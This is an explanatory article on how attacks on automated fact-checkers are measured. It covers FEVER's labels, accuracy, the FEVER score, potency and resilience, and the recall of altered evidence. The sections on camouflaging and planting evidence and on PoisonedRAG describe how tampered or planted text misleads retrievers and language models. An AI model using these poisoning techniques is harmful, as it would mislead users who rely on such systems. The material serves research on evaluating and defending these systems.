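# Measuring the robustness of automated fact-checking: accuracy, recall of altered evidence, and verdicts that become "not enough information"

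## How does automated fact-checking work, and where can it be attacked?

Automated fact-checking uses software to judge whether a factual claim is true, usually by finding written evidence and comparing the claim with it. Interest in it comes largely from journalism, where checking by hand is too slow for the volume of false material online. *Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking* (Liu, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into four tasks: picking out claims worth checking, retrieving evidence, predicting a verdict and writing a justification. The two middle tasks make up claim verification, which means deciding from the retrieved evidence whether a claim is supported, refuted or undecidable.

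An automated fact-checker's verdict depends on the text it retrieves, and much of that text comes from pages that anyone can edit. An attacker can therefore change a verdict without changing the claim or the software. The obvious measure of the damage is the increase in wrong verdicts. *Fact-Saboteurs* (Abdelnabi and Fritz, 2023) also reports how much of the tampered text the system still retrieved and what share of the changed verdicts became "not enough information". Interpreting these two figures requires knowing how the system reaches a verdict and how its test data was created.

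### From claim to verdict

Abdelnabi and Fritz ran their attacks on FEVER (Fact Extraction and VERification), a dataset of 185,445 short claims that annotators wrote from Wikipedia and then checked against it. Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) introduced the dataset in *FEVER*, along with a simple system whose three steps later systems have mostly kept. One of Abdelnabi and Fritz's examples is a false claim about a Korean television show, "Weekly Idol is hosted by Yoo Jae Suk."

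The first step is document retrieval. The main system under attack, KGAT (Kernel Graph Attention Network), extracts phrases from the claim that might name a person or thing, here presumably "Weekly Idol" and "Yoo Jae Suk", and submits them to Wikipedia's search function. The second step is sentence selection. A language model called BERT scores each sentence on the retrieved pages for relevance to the claim, and the system keeps the five highest-scoring sentences. These two steps form the retriever. The verifier then receives the claim, the five sentences and their page titles, and returns one of three verdicts: supported (SUP), refuted (REF) or not enough information (NEI). For the Weekly Idol claim, the decisive sentence is "The show is hosted by comedian Jeong Hyeong don and rapper Defconn." If the retriever selects it, the verdict should be REF.

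An attacker can exploit the five-sentence limit, because a sentence pushed from fifth place to sixth has no influence on the verdict. Without an attack, the evidence seldom falls outside the top five. *Fine-grained Fact Verification with Kernel Graph Attention Network* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2019), which introduced KGAT, reports a recall of 94.37% for the top five on FEVER's development set, which Abdelnabi and Fritz later used for their attacks. Precision was only 27.29%, so on average fewer than two of the five sentences were ones that annotators had marked as evidence. The verifier has to pick out the useful sentence from several that only share a topic with the claim.

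KGAT does this with a weighted sum. For a claim c and a set D of five sentences e₁ to e₅, the probability of a verdict y is

P(y | c, D) = Σₚ P(y | c, eₚ, D) × P(eₚ | c, D)

The first factor is the probability of the verdict judged from sentence eₚ, considering the other four. The second is the weight of that sentence, and the five weights add up to one. Suppose, as an invented example, that the sentence about the two hosts has a weight of 0.8 and gives REF a probability of 0.9, while the other four share the remaining 0.2 and each give REF a probability of 0.1. The overall probability of REF is then 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. If an attacker damages the host sentence so that another uninformative sentence replaces it in the top five, the probability of REF falls to 0.1, and a verifier that works as intended will put most of the rest on NEI. If a false sentence naming Yoo Jae Suk as host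 enters the top five with a large weight, the probability shifts towards SUP.

### Where the labels come from

The claims in FEVER are artificial. Annotators received a sentence from the introduction of a popular Wikipedia page and wrote claims, each about a single fact. They then altered the claims by rephrasing or negating them, replacing something in them with a similar or dissimilar thing, or making them more general or more specific. For example, "Barack Obama toured the UK" could become "Barack Obama visited France". Some of these changes made a true claim false, and others made it impossible to check.

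In a separate round, annotators who knew the page but not the original sentence labelled each claim. For SUP and REF they also recorded the sentences that justified the label, called the gold evidence. This evidence comes in sets, each containing just enough sentences to decide the claim. In 16.82% of cases the claim needs more than one sentence. To confirm that the Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the United States, a reader needs one sentence placing the riots in Los Angeles County and another, from a different page, giving the county's rank. An attacker who spoils either sentence makes the set insufficient. But for the claim "Akshay Kumar is an actor", a more thorough annotator added 34 further sentences, mostly from lists of his films, and hiding one of those would achieve very little.

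Gold evidence is also incomplete. The organisers advised annotators to spend no more than two or three minutes on a claim. Thorne and colleagues then had expert annotators search all of Wikipedia for a 1% sample without a time limit and, compared with that search, the ordinary annotators had found 72.36% of the evidence. An attack may therefore spoil every gold sentence for a claim and still leave usable evidence that nobody recorded.

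According to the guidelines, the "not enough information" (NEI) label applies when no amount of information in Wikipedia could support or refute the claim. Annotators gave these claims a label but no evidence sentences, as *A Review on Fact Extraction and Verification* (2020) also notes, so NEI claims have no gold evidence. Wikipedia may well contain related text, though. For example, it calls Shakira a Colombian singer, but the organisers preferred NEI for "Shakira is Canadian" because a person can hold two citizenships. The retriever still returns sentences for an NEI claim, but none of them should settle it, so there is no deciding evidence for an attacker to hide.

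In practice, the "not enough information" (NEI) label means that an annotator did not find sufficient evidence, though some may exist. *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) describes how volunteers re-examined 618 claims on which competing systems had failed. New evidence supported 44 of the claims labelled NEI and refuted another 43. Because the sample was weighted towards claims that many systems got wrong, these numbers do not give an error rate for the whole dataset.

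The missing evidence also affected how verifiers learned the NEI label, because they train on claims paired with sentences and NEI claims had none. For their baseline, Thorne and colleagues tried two substitutes: a random sentence from Wikipedia, and a sentence from the page that the retriever ranked closest to the claim. A verifier trained on random sentences tended to label related but uninformative text as support or refutation. One trained on sentences from the closest page did better, presumably because it had learned to return NEI for text that is on topic but doesn't settle the claim. An attack that successfully hides the evidence leaves the verifier with this kind of text.

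### Attacks on the claim and attacks on the evidence

Most published attacks target the claim rather than the evidence. The survey by Liu and colleagues lists 38 attacks that alter or invent claims, 13 that alter or invent evidence, and a smaller number that fabricate matching pairs of claims and evidence. An attack on the claim can be as simple as adding a typing error or replacing "Harvard University" with "university". When researchers rephrased FEVER claims in conversational English, the recall of one document retriever dropped from 90% to 72.2%.

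Such tests show how sensitive a system is to phrasing, but they assume that the evidence is true and intact, so they do not cover an adversary who edits the source. According to Abdelnabi and Fritz, only one earlier study, by Du, Bosselut and Manning, had looked at automated manipulation of evidence. When only the claim changes, there is no altered evidence (sentences or documents that the attacker edited or added), so a test cannot measure how much of it the system retrieved.

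Abdelnabi and Fritz sort attacks on evidence by the attacker's goal. Camouflaging makes the needed evidence hard to retrieve or useless for the verdict. In the Weekly Idol case, the attacker might replace the sentence that names the two hosts with "The show has a comedian and a rapper as hosts." This is true but omits the names that refute the claim. Another method swaps letters for look-alike characters from other alphabets, which people don't notice but which stop the software from recognising the words. Camouflaging aims to change the verdict from SUP or REF to NEI. This is in effect a denial of service for the user, because the system abstains on a claim it could have decided.

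Planting adds false evidence to obtain a chosen wrong verdict. Here the attacker might add "The show is hosted by Yoo Jae Suk and Kim Jong Un", which agrees with the false claim. The attacker wants to change the verdict from REF or NEI to SUP, so that the system appears to confirm a falsehood to the user. In principle an attacker could also plant evidence against a true claim, but would first need a suitable counterclaim. Abdelnabi and Fritz wrote counterclaims by hand for 150 SUP claims and had limited success.

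Both terms describe what the attacker intends, and an attack that fails to produce the intended verdict can still produce a wrong one. A half-spoiled sentence meant to produce NEI may result in SUP, and a clumsy false sentence meant to produce SUP may result in NEI.

Attackers also differ in whether they can replace existing evidence or only add new text beside it, for example by creating a new page. In Abdelnabi and Fritz's experiments, camouflaging required the ability to replace evidence, while planting worked with either ability. This is roughly what one would expect, since an added sentence leaves the original in place. Abdelnabi and Fritz don't call it a rule, because future attacks might add text that pushes the original out of the top results.

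Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows about the target. A white-box attacker has the target model and can test changes on it. A black-box attacker can at most query the target, or has to train a substitute and hope that the results carry over. Abdelnabi and Fritz mostly gave their attacker the same retriever as the target, but never the same verifier, and never told it which sentences were gold evidence. Attacks that edited existing text altered the sentences that the attacker's own retriever ranked highest for the claim, so the altered evidence overlaps with the gold evidence but is not identical to it.

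### Tampering on Wikipedia

People with an interest in what Wikipedia says do edit it covertly, and some are paid for it. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) reported that Portland Communications, a London public-relations firm, had hired a middleman to change pages for its clients. Some of the edits obscured mentions of a major terrorist-financing case involving Qatari businessmen. Neither Portland nor Qatar responded to the Bureau, and The Jerusalem Post treats the matter as an allegation. Air Mail's *Inside the Wiki Laundry* quotes the Bureau's further findings that the edits buried references to critical reporting on Qatar before the 2022 World Cup, removed evidence that a Gates-funded project had failed, and promoted one side in Libya's government over the other. The first two closely resemble camouflaging. The Libyan edits are closer to planting, although one-sided text is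 not necessarily false.

Small edits may be the most effective. In Citizen Lab's *London PR Firm Rewrites Wikipedia for Governments and Billionaires* (2026), the researcher Alberto Fittarelli argues that they make a narrative credible because hardly anyone notices them. Wikipedia's volunteers catch some. As a real counterpart to their attacks, Abdelnabi and Fritz cite an attempted edit that changed the description of a back operation from "controversial" to "well documented and studied". According to The Atlantic's *The Covert World of People Trying to Edit Wikipedia—for Pay* (2015), a physician who was watching the page in January 2013 rejected the change. But Abdelnabi and Fritz also point to a campaign on the Croatian Wikipedia that lasted almost a decade.

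All of these edits were aimed at human readers, and none is known to have been an attack on fact-checking software. But they show that people have the motive and the means to alter the pages where such software would look for evidence. The extent of the danger outside the laboratory is less certain, because professional fact-checkers usually consult many sources besides Wikipedia, and Abdelnabi and Fritz did not test their altered sentences on the live site, where editors might have removed them.

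### The same number of errors from different attacks

Accuracy alone doesn't show whether an attacker wanted the system to abstain or to confirm a false claim. With its evidence intact, KGAT gave the right verdict on 71.2% of REF claims. That figure fell to 50.3% when look-alike characters camouflaged the evidence, and to 51.2% when the attacker planted sentences rewritten to agree with the false claim. FEVER's development set has 6,666 REF claims, so the two attacks differ by about 60 wrong verdicts.

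## What does a fall in accuracy show?

Accuracy is the share of claims for which a system returns the correct verdict. To measure an attack's effect, researchers run the system with and without the attack and subtract the accuracy under attack from the accuracy without it. The difference is the net increase in the share of wrong verdicts. It doesn't show what the wrong verdicts were, which claims they concerned, or whether the retriever or the verifier failed.

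The result also depends on how many attempts the attacker gets at each claim. *LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems* (2026) tested verifiers on claims rewritten in persuasive language. In its "blind" setting, the accuracy of verifiers that saw only the claim fell by up to 13.2 points on FEVER. Its "oracle" setting in effect counted a verifier as wrong on a claim if any rewritten version changed the verdict, and the same verifiers' accuracy was at most 4.3%.

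### Accuracy by label

Accuracy can also be calculated separately for claims whose true label is SUP, REF or NEI. A pooled figure can hide a large loss on one of them. The look-alike characters lowered KGAT's accuracy on REF claims by about 21 points. If they affected no other claims, they would lower its pooled accuracy on FEVER's development set by only 7 points, because REF claims make up a third of that set. In FEVER's training data, REF claims make up about a fifth, and the same loss would lower pooled accuracy by roughly 4 points.

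Gains on another label can hide even more. Suppose planted evidence makes a verifier more likely to return SUP. Its accuracy might fall by 20 points on REF claims and rise by 15 on SUP claims, and its pooled accuracy on a balanced set would then drop by less than 2 points.

Macro-F1 gives each label the same weight, however few claims it has. For one label, precision is the share of the system's verdicts with that label that are correct, and recall is the share of claims with that true label that the system identifies. (Recall for a label is therefore the same as accuracy on that label.) F1 combines the two:

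F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for all labels. On a balanced test set it is often close to accuracy, and *LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems* uses accuracy as its main measure for this reason. On an unbalanced set the two can differ widely. Liu and colleagues list results on CHEF, a dataset of 10,000 Chinese claims, where the language model GPT-3.5-Turbo reached an accuracy of 80.00% but a macro-F1 of only 55.25%. Presumably it did badly on a label with few claims. On pairs of claims and evidence that GPT-4 had generated to remove the dataset's biases, GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy was 26 points lower and its macro-F1 18 points lower, a loss of about a third of the original value in each case.

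### Correct verdicts without the evidence

A system can also return the right verdict without having found the evidence for it. The FEVER score excludes such lucky guesses. If y is the true label, v the verdict and R the set of sentences that the system returns as evidence, a claim counts as correct when

v = y, and either y = NEI or R contains at least one complete set of gold evidence

*Adversarial attacks against Fact Extraction and VERification* (Thorne and Vlachos, 2019) defines the FEVER score as the share of claims for which a system gives the correct verdict and, unless that verdict is "not enough information", also returns all the evidence needed to support it. For example, the claim about the Rodney King riots needs sentences from two pages, so a system that answers "supported" but returns only one of those sentences gets no credit.

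Thorne and colleagues report that the winning team in the first FEVER competition had a label accuracy of 68.21% and a FEVER score of 64.21%. Another entry, which its team later withdrew, had a label accuracy of 57.32% and a FEVER score of 22.89%. A later competition used a similar rule with AVeriTeC, a dataset of claims that professional fact-checkers had examined. According to *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (2024), a claim counts only if the verdict is correct and the evidence meets a quality threshold.

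The FEVER score requires no evidence for NEI claims, so a system that answers NEI to everything scores 33.33% on a balanced set, the same as its accuracy. This weakness matters for camouflaging. Edits to the evidence itself can also distort the score, because FEVER identifies a gold sentence by its page and its position on the page. If an attacker rewrites the sentence in place, a scoring program that compares only these identifiers will still accept it as gold evidence, although the decisive fact may be gone.

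The choice of measure also affects which system appears more robust. Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating adversarial attacks against multiple fact verification systems*, used rules to reword claims and tested six systems on them. The FEVER score of a system called Transformer fell from 73.87% to 56.36%, while that of a simple baseline fell from 27.73% to 18.32%. Transformer lost more points (17.5 against 9.4), but the baseline lost a larger share of its original score (34% against 24%). A weak system has few points to lose, so a small absolute loss is poor evidence of robustness. On plain accuracy, however, the baseline lost less both in points (9 against 18) and as a share of its original score (19% against 24%).

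### Two attacks with the same accuracy

Accuracy doesn't distinguish between kinds of wrong verdict, as an invented example shows. A test set contains 1,000 claims whose true label is SUP or REF, and the system judges 800 of them correctly. Of the other 200, it gives 100 the opposite verdict (SUP for REF or REF for SUP) and 100 NEI. Two attacks, A and B, each change 300 of the correct verdicts and leave all other verdicts unchanged. Attack A turns 270 of the 300 into NEI and 30 into the opposite verdict, while attack B turns 15 into NEI and 285 into the opposite verdict.

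The transition table below counts claims by their verdict before an attack (rows) and their verdict after it (columns).

**Attack A**

| Before | Correct after | Opposite after | NEI after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 500 | 30 | 270 | 800 |
| Opposite | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| NEI | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Total | 500 | 130 | 370 | 1,000 |

**Attack B**

| Before | Correct after | Opposite after | NEI after | Total |
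|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 500 | 285 | 15 | 800 |
| Opposite | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| NEI | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Total | 500 | 385 | 115 | 1,000 |

Accuracy depends only on the number of correct verdicts, which falls from 800 to 500 under both attacks. Accuracy therefore drops from 80% to 50%, a loss of 30 points, or 37.5% in relative terms. But when the system doesn't give the correct verdict, it mostly abstains after attack A and mostly asserts the reverse of the truth after attack B. Accuracy by label doesn't distinguish the attacks either if each affects SUP and REF claims equally.

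Macro-F1 does depend on the kind of error, because a false SUP verdict lowers the precision of SUP and a false NEI verdict doesn't. If the true labels are half SUP and half REF, with the errors spread evenly, macro-F1 over these two labels is about 0.61 after attack A and 0.53 after attack B. But this difference can disappear when the test set includes NEI claims. If we add 500 NEI claims, and the system judges 400 correctly and divides the rest evenly between SUP and REF, macro-F1 over three labels falls from 0.80 to about 0.60 under either attack. This happens because attack A lowers the precision of NEI, attack B lowers the precision of SUP and REF, and the effects on the average are about equal.

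Some later studies, including *Fact2Fiction* (2025), separately count how often an attack produced the intended verdict. The best-known earlier measures of attacks on fact-checkers do not count these cases separately.

### Potency and resilience

An attack that rewrites claims can change what they mean. For example, if a film's cast includes both men and women, the claim "Only men acted in the film" is false, but deleting "only" makes it true. A verifier that then answers SUP is right, but its answer is scored against the original label, so it counts as an error and the attack as a success. The attack's measured success should be reduced to account for such claims, or the attacks that most often make the original labels wrong would appear the most effective.

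Thorne and Vlachos, with colleagues, built this discount into two measures. For an attack a, the correctness rate c(a) is the share of its claims that are grammatical, correctly labelled and within the rules of the task. The researchers estimated it by annotating about 100 claims from each attack without knowing which attack had produced them. If f(s, a) is the FEVER score of system s on the claims from attack a, as a number between 0 and 1, then

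raw potency(a) = average of 1 − f(s, a) over all systems s

adjusted potency(a) = c(a) × raw potency(a)

resilience(s) = Σₐ c(a) × f(s, a) / Σₐ c(a)

The 2019 comparison calls the adjusted figure "potency", but some other papers use that word for the raw figure. Resilience is a weighted average of a system's scores, in which attacks that produce more valid claims count for more.

The six systems were the four best from the first FEVER competition (NSMN, HexaF, Enhanced ESIM and Transformer) and two baselines. One attack used 61 handwritten rules. For example, the rules turned "Bullitt is a movie directed by Phillip D'Antoni" into "There is a movie directed by Phillip D'Antoni called Bullitt" or into its negation. A second attack, SEARs, searched automatically for rewordings that changed a model's verdict. A third replaced words with related words from a dictionary and then translated the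 claim into another language and back. The researchers drew a balanced sample of 1,000 claims from each attack.

| Claims | Raw potency (%) | Correctness rate (%) | Adjusted potency (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten rules | 63.16 | 89.5 | 56.53 |
| Unmodified claims | 44.79 | 97.0 | 43.46 |
| SEARs, rules from the full development set | 57.84 | 62.5 | 36.15 |
| Dictionary and translation | 65.64 | 34.0 | 22.32 |

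The six systems had an average FEVER score of 36.84% on the claims generated by handwritten rules, which gives a raw potency of 63.16%. Multiplying this by 0.895 to account for invalid claims gives an adjusted potency of 56.53%. The translated claims caused the most errors, but only about a third of them were valid, so after the same adjustment they rank below unaltered claims.

The row for unmodified claims also shows that potency measures the systems' total error rate, not the increase caused by an attack. The systems failed on 44.79% of these claims, and the handwritten rules raised that rate by about 18 points.

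The discount is crude because multiplying by the correctness rate treats errors as equally common among valid and spoiled claims, and they may not be. Two thirds of the translated claims broke the rules and about two thirds of the verdicts on translated claims were wrong, so in principle nearly all the errors could have fallen on spoiled claims. In their earlier paper, Thorne and Vlachos defined the measure more strictly. Under that definition, only errors on claims that passed inspection count, and the discount is applied afterwards, so someone has to inspect every claim.

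Attacks on evidence require a different correction. They don't change the claim or whether it is true, but the remaining text may no longer justify the original verdict. Abdelnabi and Fritz deliberately allow this, because an attacker who wants to hide a fact has no reason to preserve the evidence for it.

Transformer had the highest resilience, at 58.66%, although it had come fourth in the original competition. NSMN, the original winner, followed with 51.09%. Transformer's lead seems to come partly from how it failed. Thorne and colleagues found that, on claims from the handwritten rules, Transformer mostly answered NEI and Enhanced ESIM mostly answered SUP. In a balanced set, a third of the claims are NEI and require no evidence, so a system that falls back on NEI keeps a good part of its score.

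The earlier paper by Thorne and Vlachos gives results for a group of claims on which that fallback is never correct. These were complex negations of SUP and REF claims, and none had the label NEI. The accuracy of the same system, there called Papelo, fell from 69.27% to 30.02%. This was the largest fall of any complete system in the comparison, although Papelo had the best overall resilience.

Retrieval results help show which part of a system failed. On the reworded claims, Enhanced ESIM's recall of gold evidence fell only from 86.04% to 80.93%, but its FEVER score fell from 62.76% to 31.53%, so most of that drop must have come from the verifier. Transformer's recall fell much further, from 71.47% to 50.00%, because it selected sentences with a model that judged whether they supported or refuted the claim, and this model performed poorly on unfamiliar wording.

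### The FEVER 2.0 competition

The organisers of FEVER then used potency and resilience to score a second competition, which Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2019) describe in *The Second Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER2.0) Shared Task*. Some teams built systems, some submitted up to 1,000 claims designed to defeat them, and the builders could then repair their systems. The organisers checked every submitted claim themselves.

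The discount changed the ranking of two attacks compared in *DeSePtion* (Hidey, Chakrabarty and colleagues, 2020). Kim and Allan's claims, mostly written by hand, had a higher raw potency than those from *DeSePtion*'s own attack (79.66% against 68.51%), but a smaller share of them were correct (64.71% against 81.44%). After the discount, Kim and Allan's attack scored 51.54% and *DeSePtion*'s scored 55.79%. The winning attack, which used a version of the language model GPT-2 to write claims from linked Wikipedia pages, scored 66.83%. Another team scored 64.79% by submitting only NEI claims, but the organisers disqualified it because the rules required equal numbers of all three labels.

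All eight systems did much worse on the attack claims than on the ordinary test set. DOMLIN had the highest ordinary FEVER score, 68.46%, but its resilience was 35.82%. Papelo again had the highest resilience, 37.31%, although its ordinary score was the lowest of any system except the baseline. On balanced claims, a system that always answers NEI would have a resilience of about 33%, roughly level with the fourth-placed system and ahead of the four below it. One team submitted a repaired version of its system, which raised its resilience from 32.92% to 36.61%.

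In some attacks the systems returned correct verdicts without correct evidence. Label accuracy was 16.12% on claims that required comparing the sizes of geographical regions and 43.06% on nine paraphrased claims. The FEVER score was zero in both cases, because no system had both the label and the evidence right for any of the claims. With so few claims, the exact percentages mean little.

Hidey and colleagues also divided their results by label. Their "multi-hop" claims, which combine facts from more than one page, had a potency of 88% for SUP claims, 93% for REF claims and 50% for NEI claims. The pooled figure would be about 76%. Some of the difference between labels comes from the scoring rule, which requires no evidence for an NEI claim. A system that fails to connect two pages is also likely to answer NEI, which is the correct verdict for the NEI claims.

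### Comparing verdicts on the same claims

A fall in accuracy may be due to chance, especially on a small test set. A significance test needs to treat the before-and-after verdicts as paired, because both runs use the same claims. An easy claim is likely to receive the correct verdict both times, and a hard one the wrong verdict. A test that treats the two runs as separate samples counts this variation between claims as noise and may miss a real effect.

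McNemar's test uses only the claims on which the outcome changed. Consider 100 claims:

| | Correct after | Wrong after |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before | 68 | 12 |
| Wrong before | 3 | 17 |

Accuracy falls from 80% to 71%. Twelve verdicts went from right to wrong, and three went the other way, perhaps because the attack happened to remove a misleading sentence. If the attack made no difference to accuracy, changes in either direction would be equally likely. With b = 12 and c = 3, the test statistic is

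(b − c)² / (b + c) = (12 − 3)² / 15 = 5.4

A value at least this large would occur by chance about 2% of the time. Since this is an approximation and there are only 15 changes, an exact calculation is safer. The probability that 15 tosses of a fair coin would split 12 to 3 or more unevenly is 2 × 576 / 32,768, or about 3.5%. A standard test that ignored the pairing would give a probability of about 14%, and a researcher who used it would probably conclude that the attack had no demonstrable effect.

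The test requires one independent pair for each claim. Attacks on evidence fit this well because they change only the text behind the claim. Attacks on claims may not, because they can produce many versions of the same claim. Thorne and Vlachos generated 29,495 new claims from 2,708 originals, about eleven versions of each, and a system that misjudges one version will often misjudge the others. Treating every version as a separate pair would make the result look more certain than it is.

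Pairing also applies when researchers compare two systems on the same claims. Hidey and colleagues used approximate randomization, which repeatedly swaps the two systems' results at random and counts how often the difference is at least as large as the one observed. On claims joined by "and", their improved system was 40.68% accurate and their baseline was 16.95% accurate. Chance would produce a difference this large less than 1% of the time.

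The invented attacks A and B each made 300 correct verdicts wrong and no wrong verdicts correct, so McNemar's statistic is 300 for each. Both losses in accuracy are far too large to be due to chance, but the test does not distinguish a change to NEI from a change to the opposite verdict.

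## What does recall of altered evidence show?

Attack recall is the share of altered evidence that the retriever returns:

attack recall = altered sentences retrieved / all altered sentences

Recall of altered evidence measures how much of the attacker's text reached the verifier, which accuracy does not measure. Suppose attacks A and B reduce accuracy by the same amount, and each alters two sentences per claim for 1,000 claims, or 2,000 sentences in all. If the retriever returns 600 of the altered sentences under attack A and 1,900 under attack B, attack recall is 30% for A and 95% for B.

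If the number of altered sentences varies between claims, researchers must also choose how to average recall. Suppose an attacker alters one sentence for one claim and five for another, and the retriever returns one altered sentence for each. Pooling the sentences gives 2/6, or 33%, while averaging the two claims' recalls (100% and 20%) gives 60%. Abdelnabi and Fritz, whose camouflaging attacks edit up to five sentences per claim, describe their figure as a percentage of altered sentences, which suggests they pooled the sentences.

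### Gold evidence and the poisoned share

Recall of gold evidence is the share of the annotators' gold sentences that the retriever returns. It can change independently of attack recall. For the claim "Weekly Idol is hosted by Yoo Jae Suk", an attacker might remove the hosts' names from the gold sentence. If the retriever still returns that sentence, attack recall is 100%, and so is recall of gold evidence if the scoring program checks only the sentence's position. The attacker might instead leave the gold sentence unedited and add two false ones. If both enter the top five, attack recall is again 100%, but two original sentences drop out. If the gold sentence is one of them, recall of gold evidence falls to zero.

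The poisoned share has the same numerator as attack recall but a different denominator:

poisoned share = altered sentences retrieved / all sentences retrieved

The retriever returns five sentences for each of 1,000 claims, or 5,000 in total. The poisoned share is therefore 600/5,000, or 12%, under attack A and 1,900/5,000, or 38%, under attack B. This share measures how much of the text the verifier read came from the attacker, whereas attack recall measures how much of the attacker's text was retrieved.

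### What counts as high or low

A planting attack needs high attack recall, because a false sentence that the retriever does not return cannot influence the verdict. A camouflaging attack, which hides evidence, should have low attack recall. Attack A's 30% recall would be a good result for an attacker trying to hide evidence but a poor one for an attacker trying to plant it.

Judging how low a camouflaging attack's recall is requires knowing how often the retriever returned the same sentences before they were edited. Abdelnabi and Fritz do not report this baseline, but it should be close to 100% in their main experiments, because the attacker edits sentences from its own retriever's top five and the defender uses the same retriever.

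The reference level is lower when the attacker's retriever differs from the defender's, because the attacker will edit some sentences that the defender would never have retrieved. Abdelnabi and Fritz also tested two attackers of this kind, one whose retriever had the same design as the defender's but a different random starting point, and one whose retriever used an older kind of model. If the defender would have retrieved 80% of the edited sentences before the attack and retrieves 30% afterwards, the attack has reduced recall by 50 points. A reader who assumes a reference level of 100% will overestimate the loss as 70 points.

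Attack recall can also stay high because the retriever has little else to return. Suppose the retrieved pages contain only eight sentences and the attacker edits five. Only three sentences are unaltered, so the top five must include at least two altered ones, and attack recall cannot fall below 40% however well the edits disguise the evidence.

Planted text did not exist before the attack, so it has no earlier recall to compare with. A useful comparison is how often the retriever returns ordinary text on the same subject. Recall also depends on how the attacker produces the text. Abdelnabi and Fritz found that the retriever returned rewritten evidence more often than newly generated sentences, possibly because the original evidence was already relevant to the claim.

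### How the number of sentences limits the result

If an attacker alters m sentences for a claim and the retriever returns k, the number of altered sentences retrieved cannot exceed the smaller of m and k. Dividing this maximum by m and by k gives the two ceilings:

attack recall ≤ min(k, m) / m

poisoned share ≤ min(k, m) / k

For a retriever that returns five sentences, the ceilings are as follows.

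| Altered sentences per claim | Highest possible attack recall | Highest possible poisoned share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 20% |
| 2 | 100% | 40% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 50% | 100% |
| 50 | 10% | 100% |

Attack B's poisoned share of 38% is close to its maximum of 40%, though it looks moderate. An attack recall of 50% could mean that the retriever returned one of two planted sentences, or that it returned five of ten, which filled all five places.

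Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, measured both quantities for attacks on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a language model answers a question using texts that a retriever has found. They call the poisoned share "precision" and attack recall "recall". By default they planted five texts per question and retrieved five, so the two measures had the same denominator and were equal. They therefore report only the F1 score, which in this case equals both measures.

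Attack recall and the poisoned share can differ when the number of planted texts or the number of retrieved texts changes. When Zou and colleagues planted more than five texts per question, attack recall fell because only five texts could be retrieved, but the attack stayed just as effective. When they kept five planted texts and retrieved more, attack recall stayed close to 100% while the poisoned share fell. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one page, the language model gave the attacker's chosen answer to 99% of questions when it received five texts and to 41% when it received 50, about 10% of which were planted. Attack recall was nearly the same in both cases, although the attack had lost more than half its effect.

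Researchers should therefore report m and k alongside attack recall, and avoid comparing attacks with different values of m or k. Abdelnabi and Fritz edit up to five sentences in their camouflaging attacks but add only two in their planting attacks. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) restricts the attacker to one text per question, so attack recall for a single question is either 0% or 100%. If five texts are retrieved, at most 20% of them can be poisoned.

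Attack recall also depends on the wording of the claim or question. In their simpler attack, Zou and colleagues put a copy of the target question at the start of each planted text so that the retriever would rank it highly. When GPT-4 then reworded the questions, attack recall fell from 96% to 83% on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, and from 89% to 70% on another set, MS-MARCO.

### Retrieved text that does no damage

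A planted text works only if the retriever returns it and it leads the language model to the attacker's answer. Zou and colleagues tested these two conditions separately by splitting each planted text into a copy of the question and a false passage of about 30 words. The results below are for 100 questions from Natural Questions, with PaLM 2 as the language model.

| Planted text | Attack recall | Attacker's answer given |
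|---|---|---|
| Question only | 100% | 3% |
| False passage only | 48% | 69% |
| Question and false passage | 96% | 97% |

The retriever returned every copy of the bare question, but these copies contained no answer and hardly ever misled the model. The false passage alone misled it far more often, even though its attack recall was less than half as high. One reason is that a single retrieved copy can be enough to mislead the model. In another test, Zou and colleagues controlled how many of the five texts were planted. The model gave the attacker's answer for 48% of questions with one planted text, 76% with two, 84% with three, 90% with four and 100% with five.

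Some planted texts fail because they also contain the correct answer. One was meant to pass off the CH₃COO⁻ ion as the sulfate ion but mentioned that it was "typically known as the acetate ion", and GPT-3.5 answered "acetate ion". The effect also depends on the system that reads the text. With the same planted texts, the attack succeeded 97% of the time against the basic system, but 77% and 78% of the time against two more elaborate systems that judge the quality of retrieved text before using it.

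Zou and colleagues also tried the attack on 100 FEVER claims, choosing a wrong verdict as the target for each. An attacker without access to the retriever achieved an attack recall of 98% and obtained the chosen verdict for 97% of claims. An attacker with access had slightly higher recall (99%) but obtained the chosen verdict for only 88%. Zou and colleagues do not explain this difference for FEVER, but for similar results on questions they suspect that optimising the text for the retriever slightly damaged its meaning.

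Camouflaging poses the opposite problem because it can succeed even when the retriever still returns the altered sentence, such as the Weekly Idol sentence without the hosts' names. In several of Abdelnabi and Fritz's camouflaging attacks, the retriever returned more than half of the altered sentences. Low attack recall shows that the attack hid its sentences from the verifier, but high attack recall doesn't show whether those sentences still contained anything useful.

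### Fabricated articles in FEVER

*Synthetic Disinformation Attacks on Automated Fact Verification Systems* (Du, Bosselut and Manning, 2022), which Abdelnabi and Fritz built on, shows how much the results depend on the choice of denominator. Du, Bosselut and Manning generated false articles with Grover, a language model trained to write news. They gave it each claim as a headline and wikipedia.com as the place of publication, produced ten articles per claim and split them into paragraphs. The original Wikipedia text stayed in place, so this was a planting attack, in which the attacker can only add text.

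Du and colleagues tested three systems, KGAT, CorefBERT and MLA, on the REF and NEI claims in FEVER's development set. These systems rely on Wikipedia's search function, which could not have found the fabricated articles. The researchers therefore made a fabricated paragraph available for a claim if keywords in both led to the same Wikipedia page. This assumes that an attacker could get such an article into the search results by giving it a suitable title.

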